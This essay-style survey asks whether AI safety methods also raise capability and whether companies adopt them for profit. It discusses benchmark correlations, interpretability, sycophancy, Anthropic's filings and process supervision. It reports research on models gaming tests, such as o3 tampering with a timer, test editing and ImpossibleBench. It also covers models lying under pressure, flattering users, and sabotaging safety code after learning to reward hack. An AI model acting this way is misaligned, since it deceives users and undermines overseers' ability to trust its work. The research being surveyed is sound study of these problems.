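Applying the rule requires some idea of the default. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure it for a wide range of safety benchmarks. (Hendrycks and Mazeika were among the colleagues.) They took 26 chat models and collected their scores on 12 capability tests, covering things like mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. Model $i$'s capability score is

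$$C_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is its rescaled score on test $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that test. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is reversed. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

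In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model. The correlations for the two calibration measures, which assess whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, use accuracy on a knowledge test instead of the capability score.

| What the test measures | Benchmark or metric | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
| Knowledge of ethical norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
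| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safety training (jailbreaks) | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

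Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track general capability and computing power. They use the term "safetywashing" for cases where developers present capability gains as progress on safety, whether or not the developers mean to mislead.

The two calibration results show how much can depend on the choice of metric. A model that reports its confidence honestly has an average Brier penalty of $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that it is right. The penalty is 0.21 for a model that is right 70% of the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time, although both are equally honest. RMS calibration error measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, so both models would get a perfect score of zero.

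"Around half" depends heavily on what counts as a safety benchmark. The study includes GPQA, the science exam from the reasoning experiments above, because researchers use it to study how people can supervise models that know more than they do. Those supervision experiments look at how much the supervision helps, and the model's raw score was never meant to measure safety. Benchmarks near the 40% line are also hard to classify, because with 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true one anywhere between roughly 0 and 70%. The results around 80% are much more reliable.

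A strong negative correlation with capability also needs care. Bigger models score worse on WMDP, so it isn't much use for safetywashing. But with a correlation of −87.5%, the score still mostly reflects capability, and a developer could improve it by training a worse model. A researcher who claims to have removed dangerous knowledge therefore also needs to apply the second step of Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule.

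Finally, a correlation across models doesn't show whether a particular method works. *Addition by Subtraction* compared each model with itself and found that TruthfulQA scores rose far more than the others, which a general gain in capability can't explain. Ren and colleagues discuss holding the model constant in this way, but doubt that developers will keep doing so once a benchmark becomes popular. They cite Google DeepMind, which reported a set of questions as a safety metric even though the creators of the set had included it only as a question-answering comparison for the real bias test. This is a good reason to design benchmarks that don't depend on such restraint.

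### Honesty and agents since 2025

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) try to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They first give a model a task that pressures it to say something false, such as writing a press statement. They then ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms to find out what it believes. The model lies if its statement contradicts its belief. A model that says something false that it believes is inaccurate but honest.

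Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Some of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, which counts a model as lying only when it contradicts a belief it holds consistently. Weak models presumably lack such beliefs more often, so they would be counted as lying less often. Even so, there's no sign here that honesty under pressure improves simply because a model is trained with more computing power.

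*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models will take dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety. It measured capability by LMArena ratings, which come from people voting for the answers they prefer. *Safetywashing* had classed the same leaderboard as an *alignment* benchmark, so researchers who study this relationship disagree about whether some tests measure capability or alignment.

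The relationship between capability and safety can also change with the models in the sample. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for agents and several outside tests. Scores on two knowledge exams correlated at +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When the researchers enlarged the sample to about 40 models, the last two correlations became −0.16 and +0.34. Both changes could be due to chance, so it is uncertain even whether more capable models tend to be more or less safe by default.

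Wang and colleagues first found an apparent trade-off among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. The trade-off disappeared with 18 models, where the correlation was +0.02. They calculated that a quarter of random seven-model samples from the 18 would show a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

They also found that a benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on how researchers score it. R-Judge asks a model to read records of agents' actions and identify the unsafe ones. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of +0.71 with general knowledge, but the share of safe records that models recognised as safe had a correlation of only +0.16. The benchmark's main score has a worse problem, because a program that labelled every record unsafe would get 0.69, which is higher than the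 scores of five of the 21 models tested.

For agents, safety may even fall by default as capability rises. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more. If so, a method that raised capability without changing safety would do better than the default. It would pass Hendrycks and Mazeika's basic rule, but probably not the cautious one.

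All of these comparisons also depend on safety scores that have their own weaknesses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% score safety only as pass or fail, ignoring how bad a failure would be. On such a benchmark, a method that prevents ten rude replies can score higher than one that prevents a single disaster.

### Interpretability, where there is nothing to score

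The rule is hardest to apply to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. An interpretability result usually adds knowledge without changing any model, so it doesn't affect either score. *Safetywashing* left this area out because the area had no well-established benchmarks.

Defenders of interpretability research think that safety may depend on it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that training could produce models that deceive people and seek power, and that researchers need to see inside models much more clearly to deal with this. But understanding how a model works may also help people build a better one.

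*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, presents H3 as the first real example of interpretability research contributing to AI capabilities. H3 is a language model design published in December 2022. The usual design, the transformer, compares every word in a text with the others, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation in that step. H3 replaces most of these comparisons with a running summary, so doubling the length only slightly more than doubles the computation. Its designers wanted it to handle a simple memory task that transformers do well, and their sketch of how transformers do it drew on a paper by another group, Anthropic, about induction heads. These are parts of a language model that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. The designers of Hyena, which builds on H3, also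 credited interpretability research.

The post's author doubted that either design would speed up AI much. A commenter knew of other capability papers that credited interpretability, but of none that had contributed to the leading models. This is only mildly reassuring. As the commenter also said, so few new designs last that each case is weak evidence, and a single success could have a very large effect. H3 has also had more influence than the post's author expected. Its design contributed to Mamba, an architecture that AI21 and other companies have since combined with transformer layers in models they released. It is hard to say how much of this is due to research on induction heads, because H3's designers might well have arrived at the same design without it.

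The induction-heads paper would have passed even the cautious version of the rule, because it didn't offer a better way to train a model and the gain in capability came later, from other people. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether others could use a method to raise capabilities, but nobody can answer that question about an insight by running a benchmark.

Commenters on the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* disagreed about whether discoveries about networks will usually help capability more than alignment. One argued that most discoveries can be used for either, but that capability will usually benefit more because it's easier to improve and more people work on it. Another replied that one more way to improve capability may make little difference if there are already many, whereas a single workable approach to alignment could be hugely valuable if there are hardly any. Which of them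 is right depends on how often interpretability produces such an approach.

Commenters mentioned some candidates. Activation additions steer a model by adding numbers to its internal signals as it runs, and a similar technique grew out of interpretability work on a model trained to play the board game Othello. Ren and colleagues found that interventions on a model's internal representations partly improved its honesty on MASK. This is a real safety use on a test where bigger models do no better by default, but the model still lied often after the interventions.

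The critic advised studying models' values in particular, so that any use of the results would probably be for alignment. The objection is that targeted research only helps with problems people already know about. Broader research might reveal a danger that nobody had thought to look for.

Researchers can do the work without publishing it, so whether to publish is a separate question. The case study describes externalities as a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, and suggests learning from military research, where scientists share results with one another but not the public. It also says that secrecy would greatly harm scientific progress, and it reaches no firm conclusion. One commenter firmly favors publishing, arguing that barriers to it would be "toxic" to a young field with a lot left to do. The commenter also tells junior researchers to worry less,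 because their first papers are unlikely to have any effect, good or bad.

Secrecy also does less to prevent capability gains than it seems to when the research takes place inside a company that builds leading models. Whether or not Anthropic publishes its discoveries, it can use them to improve its products. Keeping them private stops both competitors and outside safety researchers from using them.

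### Should safety researchers avoid useful work?

A researcher can easily satisfy the cautious rule by choosing a method that is ineffective. Methods that get models to do what people intend will often make the models more useful, so avoiding all externalities could mean avoiding many of the methods that matter. The rule would have excluded InstructGPT, for example.

Hendrycks and Mazeika would probably accept that last result. They argue that training on users' preferences can amount to making models smarter, because users prefer smarter models. They would rather researchers taught models about lasting human values such as friendship and knowledge. They also think many important safety problems don't require advances in capability. Jailbreaks seem to be one, given the weak and unstable correlations above. But having such problems to work on doesn't help with a problem whose only promising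 solutions also make models more capable.

A second objection is that a method can be valuable *because* it raises both safety and capability. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that some methods could give developers more safety at any given level of performance. In the invented example, method A adds 4 points of safety beyond the default and method B adds 8. If more than twice as many companies adopt A because it improves their products, A adds more safety across the industry. But those companies' systems would also be 10 points more capable, and no benchmark can measure how much danger that adds. People should favour A if they think the added danger is very small, and B if they think it is large.

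The answer depends partly on how many others are working on capability. If thousands of people would soon have found the same 10 points, A's externality does little harm. AE Studio relies on this argument. Hendrycks and Mazeika instead conclude from the same fact that safety researchers can leave capability to everyone else and use the results later. The two conclusions are compatible, since a small externality in a crowded field is neither a strong reason to abandon a good safety method nor a reason to choose one.

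### What alignment researchers told AE Studio

The main evidence on what researchers themselves think comes from a survey by AE Studio. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, published in May 2024, reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers on a five-point agreement scale. About 70% disagreed with a statement opposing work that might advance capabilities, although respondents had expected their colleagues to be much more hostile to such work.

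AE Studio thinks respondents see capability research as moving too fast for alignment research to add much to it. That's plausible, but it's a guess about their reasons. Most respondents were concerned about the speed of AI, since more than 60% supported pausing it or slowing it dramatically.

One critic, who gave up on the survey partway through because they found it long and poorly phrased, suspected that the people who finished it were more junior and less involved than "alignment researcher" suggests. AE Studio had recruited almost everyone through forum posts, and its *Survey for alignment researchers!* encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to take part. AE Studio replied to the critic that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and other well-known organisations. This mostly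 answers the doubt about how involved they were, although it doesn't make them a random sample.

The wording is a bigger problem. Two respondents told AE Studio that the questions on capabilities were unclear. The statement rejected by 70% of respondents also amounts to a ban, which Hendrycks and Mazeika never proposed. A researcher who followed their basic rule exactly, measuring externalities and preferring methods that beat the default, could still have strongly disagreed with the statement. To learn whether researchers accept that rule, AE Studio would have had to ask how large a gain in capability they would tolerate for a given gain in safety.

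## Do companies adopt alignment methods because they pay?

Companies decide which alignment methods end up in products. Optimists expect them to adopt the methods that make money, and they mostly have. But a company can often adopt only the profitable part of a method. And when customers prefer a model that behaves badly, the same profit incentive discourages alignment.

### The argument for adoption

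Elicit, which sells an AI assistant for finding and summarising research papers, calls an investment an *alignment windfall* if a company expects it to help align transformative AI and also to improve the company's bottom line over the next 3 to 12 months. If the company expects the investment to help with alignment but lose money over that period, Elicit calls it an *alignment tax*.

This definition is about money, whereas a performance tax is about how well the model works. A filter that makes a model slightly less useful is still a windfall if it attracts enough cautious business customers. A method that makes a model much better but takes three years to pay for itself is not.

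The argument assumes that a company picks the most profitable option it knows about. Competition largely forces it to, because a company that spends heavily on safety that customers don't notice has less to spend on things they do notice, and a less careful competitor can take its business. So companies under pressure cut costly safety measures and keep profitable ones. When competitors see that a profitable measure works, they copy it. Someone who wants safer AI can therefore change what companies do by making safety more profitable, or by finding methods that are already profitable and telling companies about them.

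Elicit expects this pressure to be strongest among startups. Perhaps 90% of them fail completely and 1.5% do well, but together they try a huge number of ideas, and they are more willing than big companies to work in legal and ethical grey areas. That should make them equally good at finding windfalls and at finding safety measures they can do without.

Copying is the weakest step. A company that discovers a profitable method has a reason to keep it secret for as long as possible, as Elicit acknowledges, and leading developers no longer publish many details of their training. Academics do publish, but they often can't afford the computing power to test a method at full scale. RLHF may have spread unusually easily because researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic method in 2017, years before anyone made much money from it.

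The one-year limit is another weakness. Some dangers may appear only in systems much more capable than today's. A method that addresses one of them can be a windfall only if it also does something customers will pay for within a year.

Elicit's main example of a windfall is its own product, which uses factored cognition: it splits a large task into small ones that people can check. To answer a medical question, the system might search for studies, screen each one, extract the results and then combine them, much as researchers do in a systematic review. A user who doubts the answer can look at the step that produced it. This should make the system easier to supervise than one large model that only produces a conclusion. Customers also pay for this feature, because their reputations depend on the claims they make and they need more than a plausible answer.

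Elicit is a good example of safety and profit coinciding, although the company has an interest in saying so. The two coincide only if customers care about accuracy and can check it, and if a system that splits tasks into steps keeps up with models that do them in one go. Process supervision, a related way to make reasoning checkable, later lost ground to training that rewards only final answers.

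### How RLHF spread

AE Studio's main evidence for the argument is the wide use of RLHF, which *The case for a negative alignment tax* attributes to competition rather than concern about human extinction.

The history mostly suggests that they do. OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT and then for ChatGPT in 2022, and Anthropic and Google used it for their own assistants. In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta reported collecting more than 1.4 million human comparisons for the company's chat models. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, had publicly dismissed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, so fear of extinction is unlikely to explain an effort of that size. The same year, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced *Direct Preference Optimization*, a method that trains a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model, which made this kind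 of training affordable for small companies and hobbyists.

However, the part of RLHF that makes a model helpful spread more reliably than the part that makes it refuse. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because it found that a single model struggled to do well on both. A company that separates them can weaken the safety training without changing the rest. In September 2023, the French company Mistral released an instruction-following version of its first model and stated that the model had no moderation mechanisms. Earlier that year, the programmer Eric Hartford had published "uncensored" models, which he trained on other people's data after deleting the refusals.

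The big developers kept the refusals but competed to reduce them. When Anthropic announced Claude 3 in March 2024, it listed fewer unnecessary refusals among the improvements, and Meta did the same for Llama 3 the following month. Some of this reduction came from better judgement about which requests are dangerous. But commercial pressure also favours fewer refusals, because customers complain at once about unwanted ones, while the people harmed by a missing refusal may not be customers.

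Harmlessness still has value to companies. Nathan Labenz, who tested an early version of GPT-4 trained only to be helpful, called it "totally amoral" after it suggested targeted assassination to slow down AI. No bank or school would put that model in front of the public. Businesses will pay for a model that doesn't embarrass them, which probably explains much of the harmlessness training at AI companies that sell to them. These customers have less reason to pay for preventing harms that nobody would trace back to them.

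### Coding models that cheat

Cheating by coding models is a cleaner test of the argument, because customers and safety researchers object to the same behaviour. Developers often train these models by rewarding them when the programs they write pass automatic tests. A model can earn the reward without solving the problem, either by writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers or by editing the tests. The customer then gets software that passes every test but fails in use. Safety researchers object because the model is pursuing its reward at the expense of what the user wanted, which could be far more serious in a more powerful system.

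Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, used shortcuts or loopholes often enough for the company to warn about it in the model's documentation. Three months later, in *Introducing Claude 4*, Anthropic said that its new models were 65% less likely to do this on tasks where it is especially tempting. Anthropic put this figure in a product announcement, alongside the benchmark scores, so it evidently thought customers would care, as the adoption argument predicts.

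The incentive didn't eliminate cheating, though. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. For example, when o3 was asked to make a program faster, it tampered with the timer that measured the program's speed. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created *ImpossibleBench*, a collection of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version. Cheating is unusually tempting in these tasks, and models surely do it far less in ordinary work. But GPT-5 was one of the most popular models in the world at the time, so customers will buy a model that cheats, even though they dislike cheating, if it's good enough at everything else.

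What customers want from a repair also differs from what matters most for safety. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

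A good way to prevent this was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, presumably because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being a bad actor. A customer wants the cheating to stop and would probably never notice the wider misbehaviour. Anthropic said it had started using the technique anyway. The technique costs almost nothing, so its adoption is weak evidence about what a company would do if the fix were expensive.

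### When customers prefer flattery

A company can make its model more popular by making it sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of truth. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model praising absurd business ideas and applauding someone's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

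In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described what went wrong. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A small group of users tried the new model before the release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's standard pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company trusted the users' reactions and released the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the *New York Times* in November 2025 that people who had the flattering version were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day.

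The commercial evidence favoured the worse model, and OpenAI followed it. Three days is too short for sales to have fallen much, so public ridicule and the company's own embarrassment better explain the withdrawal. OpenAI later said it would block releases over problems like this even when user trial results look good, a promise the adoption argument gives a company no reason to make.

Experiments have since confirmed that people tend to like sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first compared 11 leading models with people who gave advice on the same personal problems. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than the people did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a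 sycophantic model or one instructed not to take their side automatically.

Participants who got the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use it again. These are self-reports after a single conversation, so they don't show that people would pay more for the model or keep using it for a year. But companies look at similar evidence when deciding whether to release an update.

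In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference on political topics. In three experiments, 3,285 participants talked to chatbots that either validated or challenged their views. People enjoyed the validating chatbots more and chose them more often. They also saw these chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as very biased, which suggests that customers may not reward honesty. Talking to a validating chatbot made participants' views more extreme.

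The third of these experiments tested validation and one-sided facts separately. People enjoyed the validation, while the one-sided facts made their views more extreme. A developer might therefore be able to keep a model warm and have it present a more balanced set of facts without losing many users. But it is hard to make a model warm and keep it accurate. When Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to be warmer, error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting false claims.

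People don't always like being flattered. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), Sun and Wang had 224 participants talk to a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and that either moved its stated position towards the participant's or left it unchanged. Moving towards the participant's position increased trust in the neutral chatbot, but it reduced trust in the complimentary one and made it seem less authentic. A company that wants to keep its users therefore has some reason to avoid obvious flattery, but less reason to avoid flattery that users don't recognise.

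Events after the withdrawal suggest that honesty hurts a company's business, but not ruinously. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic answers had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on its tests, and said that such reductions can make users less satisfied. Many users missed GPT-4o, which they found warmer, and OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and the company aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. That figure understates its popularity, because only paying customers could choose it, but a company can clearly survive disappointing the users who still wanted it.

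The cost of honesty to an AI company probably also depends on who its customers are. An assistant that agrees with its users' mistakes costs money for an accountant who uses it to check their work, or for a company whose programmers ask it whether a design is sound. These customers eventually find out that the model was wrong, while someone who asks whether they treated their sister fairly may never find out. Honesty is therefore more likely to increase profits for a company that sells mostly to professionals than for one that depends on how often people open its app.

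AE Studio wants to build "prosocial" AI, which would automatically take other people's interests into account. It expects such systems to do well partly because people prefer AI they can trust. But the experiments show that people often trust a sycophantic model more, so this preference will favor trustworthy systems only if customers can tell which systems are trustworthy.

### What companies tell their investors

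AI companies describe safety as a selling point or a cost, depending on the audience. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, argued at a *WIRED* event in December 2025 that the market will reward safe AI because no customer asks for a less safe product. She compared publishing a model's failures to a carmaker publishing its crash tests.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public required it to discuss the drawbacks as well. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, tells investors that as a public benefit corporation the company has to balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The filing also warns that the company's position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as reported in *Anthropic IPO filing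 warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anthropic refused to allow every lawful use of its models, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the filing that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case.

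Anthropic accepted this loss of business, so it does not adopt only what pays. But the disputed limits cover what customers may do with a model, which is a separate matter from the training methods that make a model follow instructions. A government that wanted an AI for autonomous weapons would presumably want a very obedient one. Refusing such a customer costs money even if alignment training as a whole makes the model more valuable.

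The filing is weak evidence about how large such costs are. Companies list everything that might go wrong in their risk factors, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Nolan counts about 94 pages of them. The tone of the rest may be more informative. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who read the filing closely, argues that it plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic apparently expects investors to see that willingness as a drawback. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* described safety as central to the brand, but advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could delay products or limit how much the company earns from its best models.

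A delayed release is the clearest case of safety costing money, because a company can't sell a model until it is out. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a launch that the safety team wants to postpone after the company has already reserved computing power and promised customers a date. Under Anthropic's written rules, staff analyse each new model for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and the company may then delay the model, restrict access or withhold it from general use. The chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already create.

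Sharma doubts that written authority is enough, and recommends that boards calculate what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. Anthropic could probably afford one such delay. According to Mowshowitz, it took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had about $131 billion in cash, nearly eight times as much. But it has also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing and has to keep growing very fast to pay for it, so repeated delays would be much harder to sustain.

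OpenAI and Anthropic have also said that how much they do for safety depends partly on what competitors do. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to stop training models if its safety measures fell short. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors raced ahead. Mowshowitz similarly reads the October filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

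A company in that position should want strong laws, since a law would impose the cost on its competitors too. Anthropic has long said that it wants them. But in October 2026 *Politico* published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the leading proposal in Congress and concluded that the company's business interests had won out. The leaked discussion draft may not be Anthropic's final position, and the company may have thought that a weaker bill was more likely to pass. Still, the draft is evidence against relying on even a safety-minded company to ask for laws that would impose costs on both it and its competitors.

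### Satisfying critics instead of customers

Customers aren't the only people who can make a safety method worth adopting. Employees, journalists, courts and governments can all impose costs on a company that does without it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines what kind of safety this pressure produces. (Redwood is a non-profit that studies how to limit the damage from misaligned AI.)

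In the simplest case, the developer shares the safety researcher's concerns but has to hurry, perhaps because a more reckless competitor is a year behind. It will then start with the safety measures that reduce risk the most for each unit of usefulness lost. A researcher can help by inventing measures that sacrifice less usefulness. A measure with a negative alignment tax would both reduce risk and extend the developer's lead, and a developer with a bigger lead can devote more effort to safety. Redwood Research adds that this second benefit is smaller than it looks, since advances soon spread to competitors through products, new hires, conversation and hacking.

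Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks look like an example of efficient buying. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its researchers described separate models that screen requests and answers for help with things like chemical and biological weapons. In tests, the screens cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also required 23.7% more computing power and raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. Few customers would pay extra for this. Anthropic began protecting its strongest model with such screens in May 2025 all the same, and by January 2026 it had a version that needed only about 1% more computing. It had adopted a method with a positive tax and then worked to reduce the tax. (Avoiding the blame for an attack with a biological weapon is worth a lot to a company too, so concern for the public need not be the whole explanation.)

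A developer that cares less about safety than its critics do, and acts mainly to satisfy them, will instead choose whatever satisfies them most cheaply. Suppose a company is willing to spend $10 million on safety, enough for either a glossy public risk report or close monitoring of the AI agents that write its own code. The monitoring might prevent five times as much harm, but if critics can see only the report, the company will choose the report.

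How well the pressure works therefore depends on who applies it. Redwood Research thinks employees are relatively well placed, because they know what would help, can check whether the company does it, and can threaten to leave. Elicit argues that most people would rather work for a company whose conduct they approve of, so safety can pay for itself by attracting talent. But if employees' opinions are poorly thought out, the measures they get the company to adopt will be too.

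Laws can turn a tax into a windfall directly. Suppose a method costs a company $20 million a year and brings in $5 million of extra sales, so that it loses $15 million by using it. A new law then imposes a $50 million fine on companies that don't use the method, and regulators catch 40% of those that break it. The yearly gain from using the method, in millions of dollars, is now

$$5 - 20 + 0.4 \times 50 = 5$$

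Regulation can lead a company with no interest in safety to adopt a method that is no cheaper or more useful than before. Elicit compares this with laws on pollution and product safety, and cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which it expected to make companies test their largest models for dangerous behaviour. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Unlike a windfall that comes from customer demand, one that depends on a rule can end with a change of government.

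Regulators may also want something different from what safety researchers want. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 for harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that this made the model refuse some questions on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. The model scored about 64%, and DeepSeek said it could have scored over 70% without the safety training. Chinese law makes companies answerable for the political content of what their models write, which probably explains at least some of the refusals. If so, DeepSeek accepted an alignment tax of six points or more to satisfy its government, largely by censoring the model.

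Even a well-meaning law has to name its measures in advance, choose ones that outsiders can verify, and survive lobbying. Ideally, the law would limit the risk itself and let companies find the cheapest way to meet the limit. Redwood Research doubts this will happen. It expects companies to run something like a 10% or 20% risk per year of AI taking over, and thinks a government that believed such figures would do something much more drastic than set a limit. So if a company's risk assessment shows that it meets a legal limit, the assessment is probably wrong. This conclusion depends on Redwood's estimate of the risk, which is far higher than most people's. Even if the true risk is small, a law would still have to choose measures that outsiders can verify.

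Public awareness works less directly than law. Volvo spent decades advertising crumple zones and airbags, and many buyers came to choose its cars for their safety. Mistakes can also be expensive. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in February 2023 after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a factual error. Elicit hopes that AI companies will one day compete on safety as Volvo did, but thinks that most have so far only tried to avoid scandals. The comparison with cars is limited because a crumple zone protects the car's buyer, while many of the worst harms from AI would fall on people who never bought the product. Pollution also harms people who weren't part of the sale, and environmental law was needed to address it.

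Redwood Research concludes that people who want safer AI should often campaign for particular measures, and judge them by how easily a company could be made to adopt them as well as by how much they reduce a model's usefulness. A measure that outsiders understand and can check may be better to demand than a more effective one they can't see. Redwood also favours methods that still work when the company using them isn't really trying, which is one reason it is interested in AI control. AI control uses monitoring and restrictions to stop a model from doing serious damage even if its alignment training has failed. Outsiders can test such a system by having people attack it, which is much easier than finding out a model's actual goals.

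## What happens when a less safe method starts to work better?

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, where a safer way of training models to reason had worked better than a less safe one. OpenAI thought this could lead more developers to use the safer method. Less than two years later, the best-documented reasoning model relied on the less safe method because it worked better. By then, some researchers also questioned which method was safer.

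### Marking the steps or the answer

OpenAI's safer method was process supervision, which rewards each correct step of a model's reasoning. Outcome supervision rewards only a correct final answer. Suppose a model makes three attempts to solve $2(x+3)=14$:

| Attempt | Step 1 | Step 2 | Answer | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2x+6=14$ | $2x=8$ | $x=4$ | Right | Every step right |
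| B | $2x+6=14$ | $2x=20$ | $x=10$ | Wrong | First mistake in step 2 |
| C | $2x+3=14$ | $2x=8$ | $x=4$ | Right | First mistake in step 1 |

Attempt C contains two mistakes that happen to cancel out. Outcome supervision rewards it as much as attempt A, so the model may learn bad algebra. Outcome supervision also marks attempt B wrong without showing that the first step was correct, which wastes much more information when a solution has fifty steps.

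The safety argument is similar. A model rewarded only for results may get them in ways nobody wanted, as coding models did when they edited the tests. If people approve each step, the model should learn to reason in ways they endorse and can follow.

### A gain of six points

The evidence came from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave the base version of GPT-4 extra training on mathematical text and taught it to write solutions one step per line. People then marked about 800,000 steps as right, wrong or ambiguous. The steps came from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The researchers mostly chose solutions that looked convincing but reached the wrong answer, and they used the marks only up to the first mistake in each solution.

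From these marks, a reward model learned to estimate the chance $p$ that each step was right. Its score for a whole solution was the chance that every step was right:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

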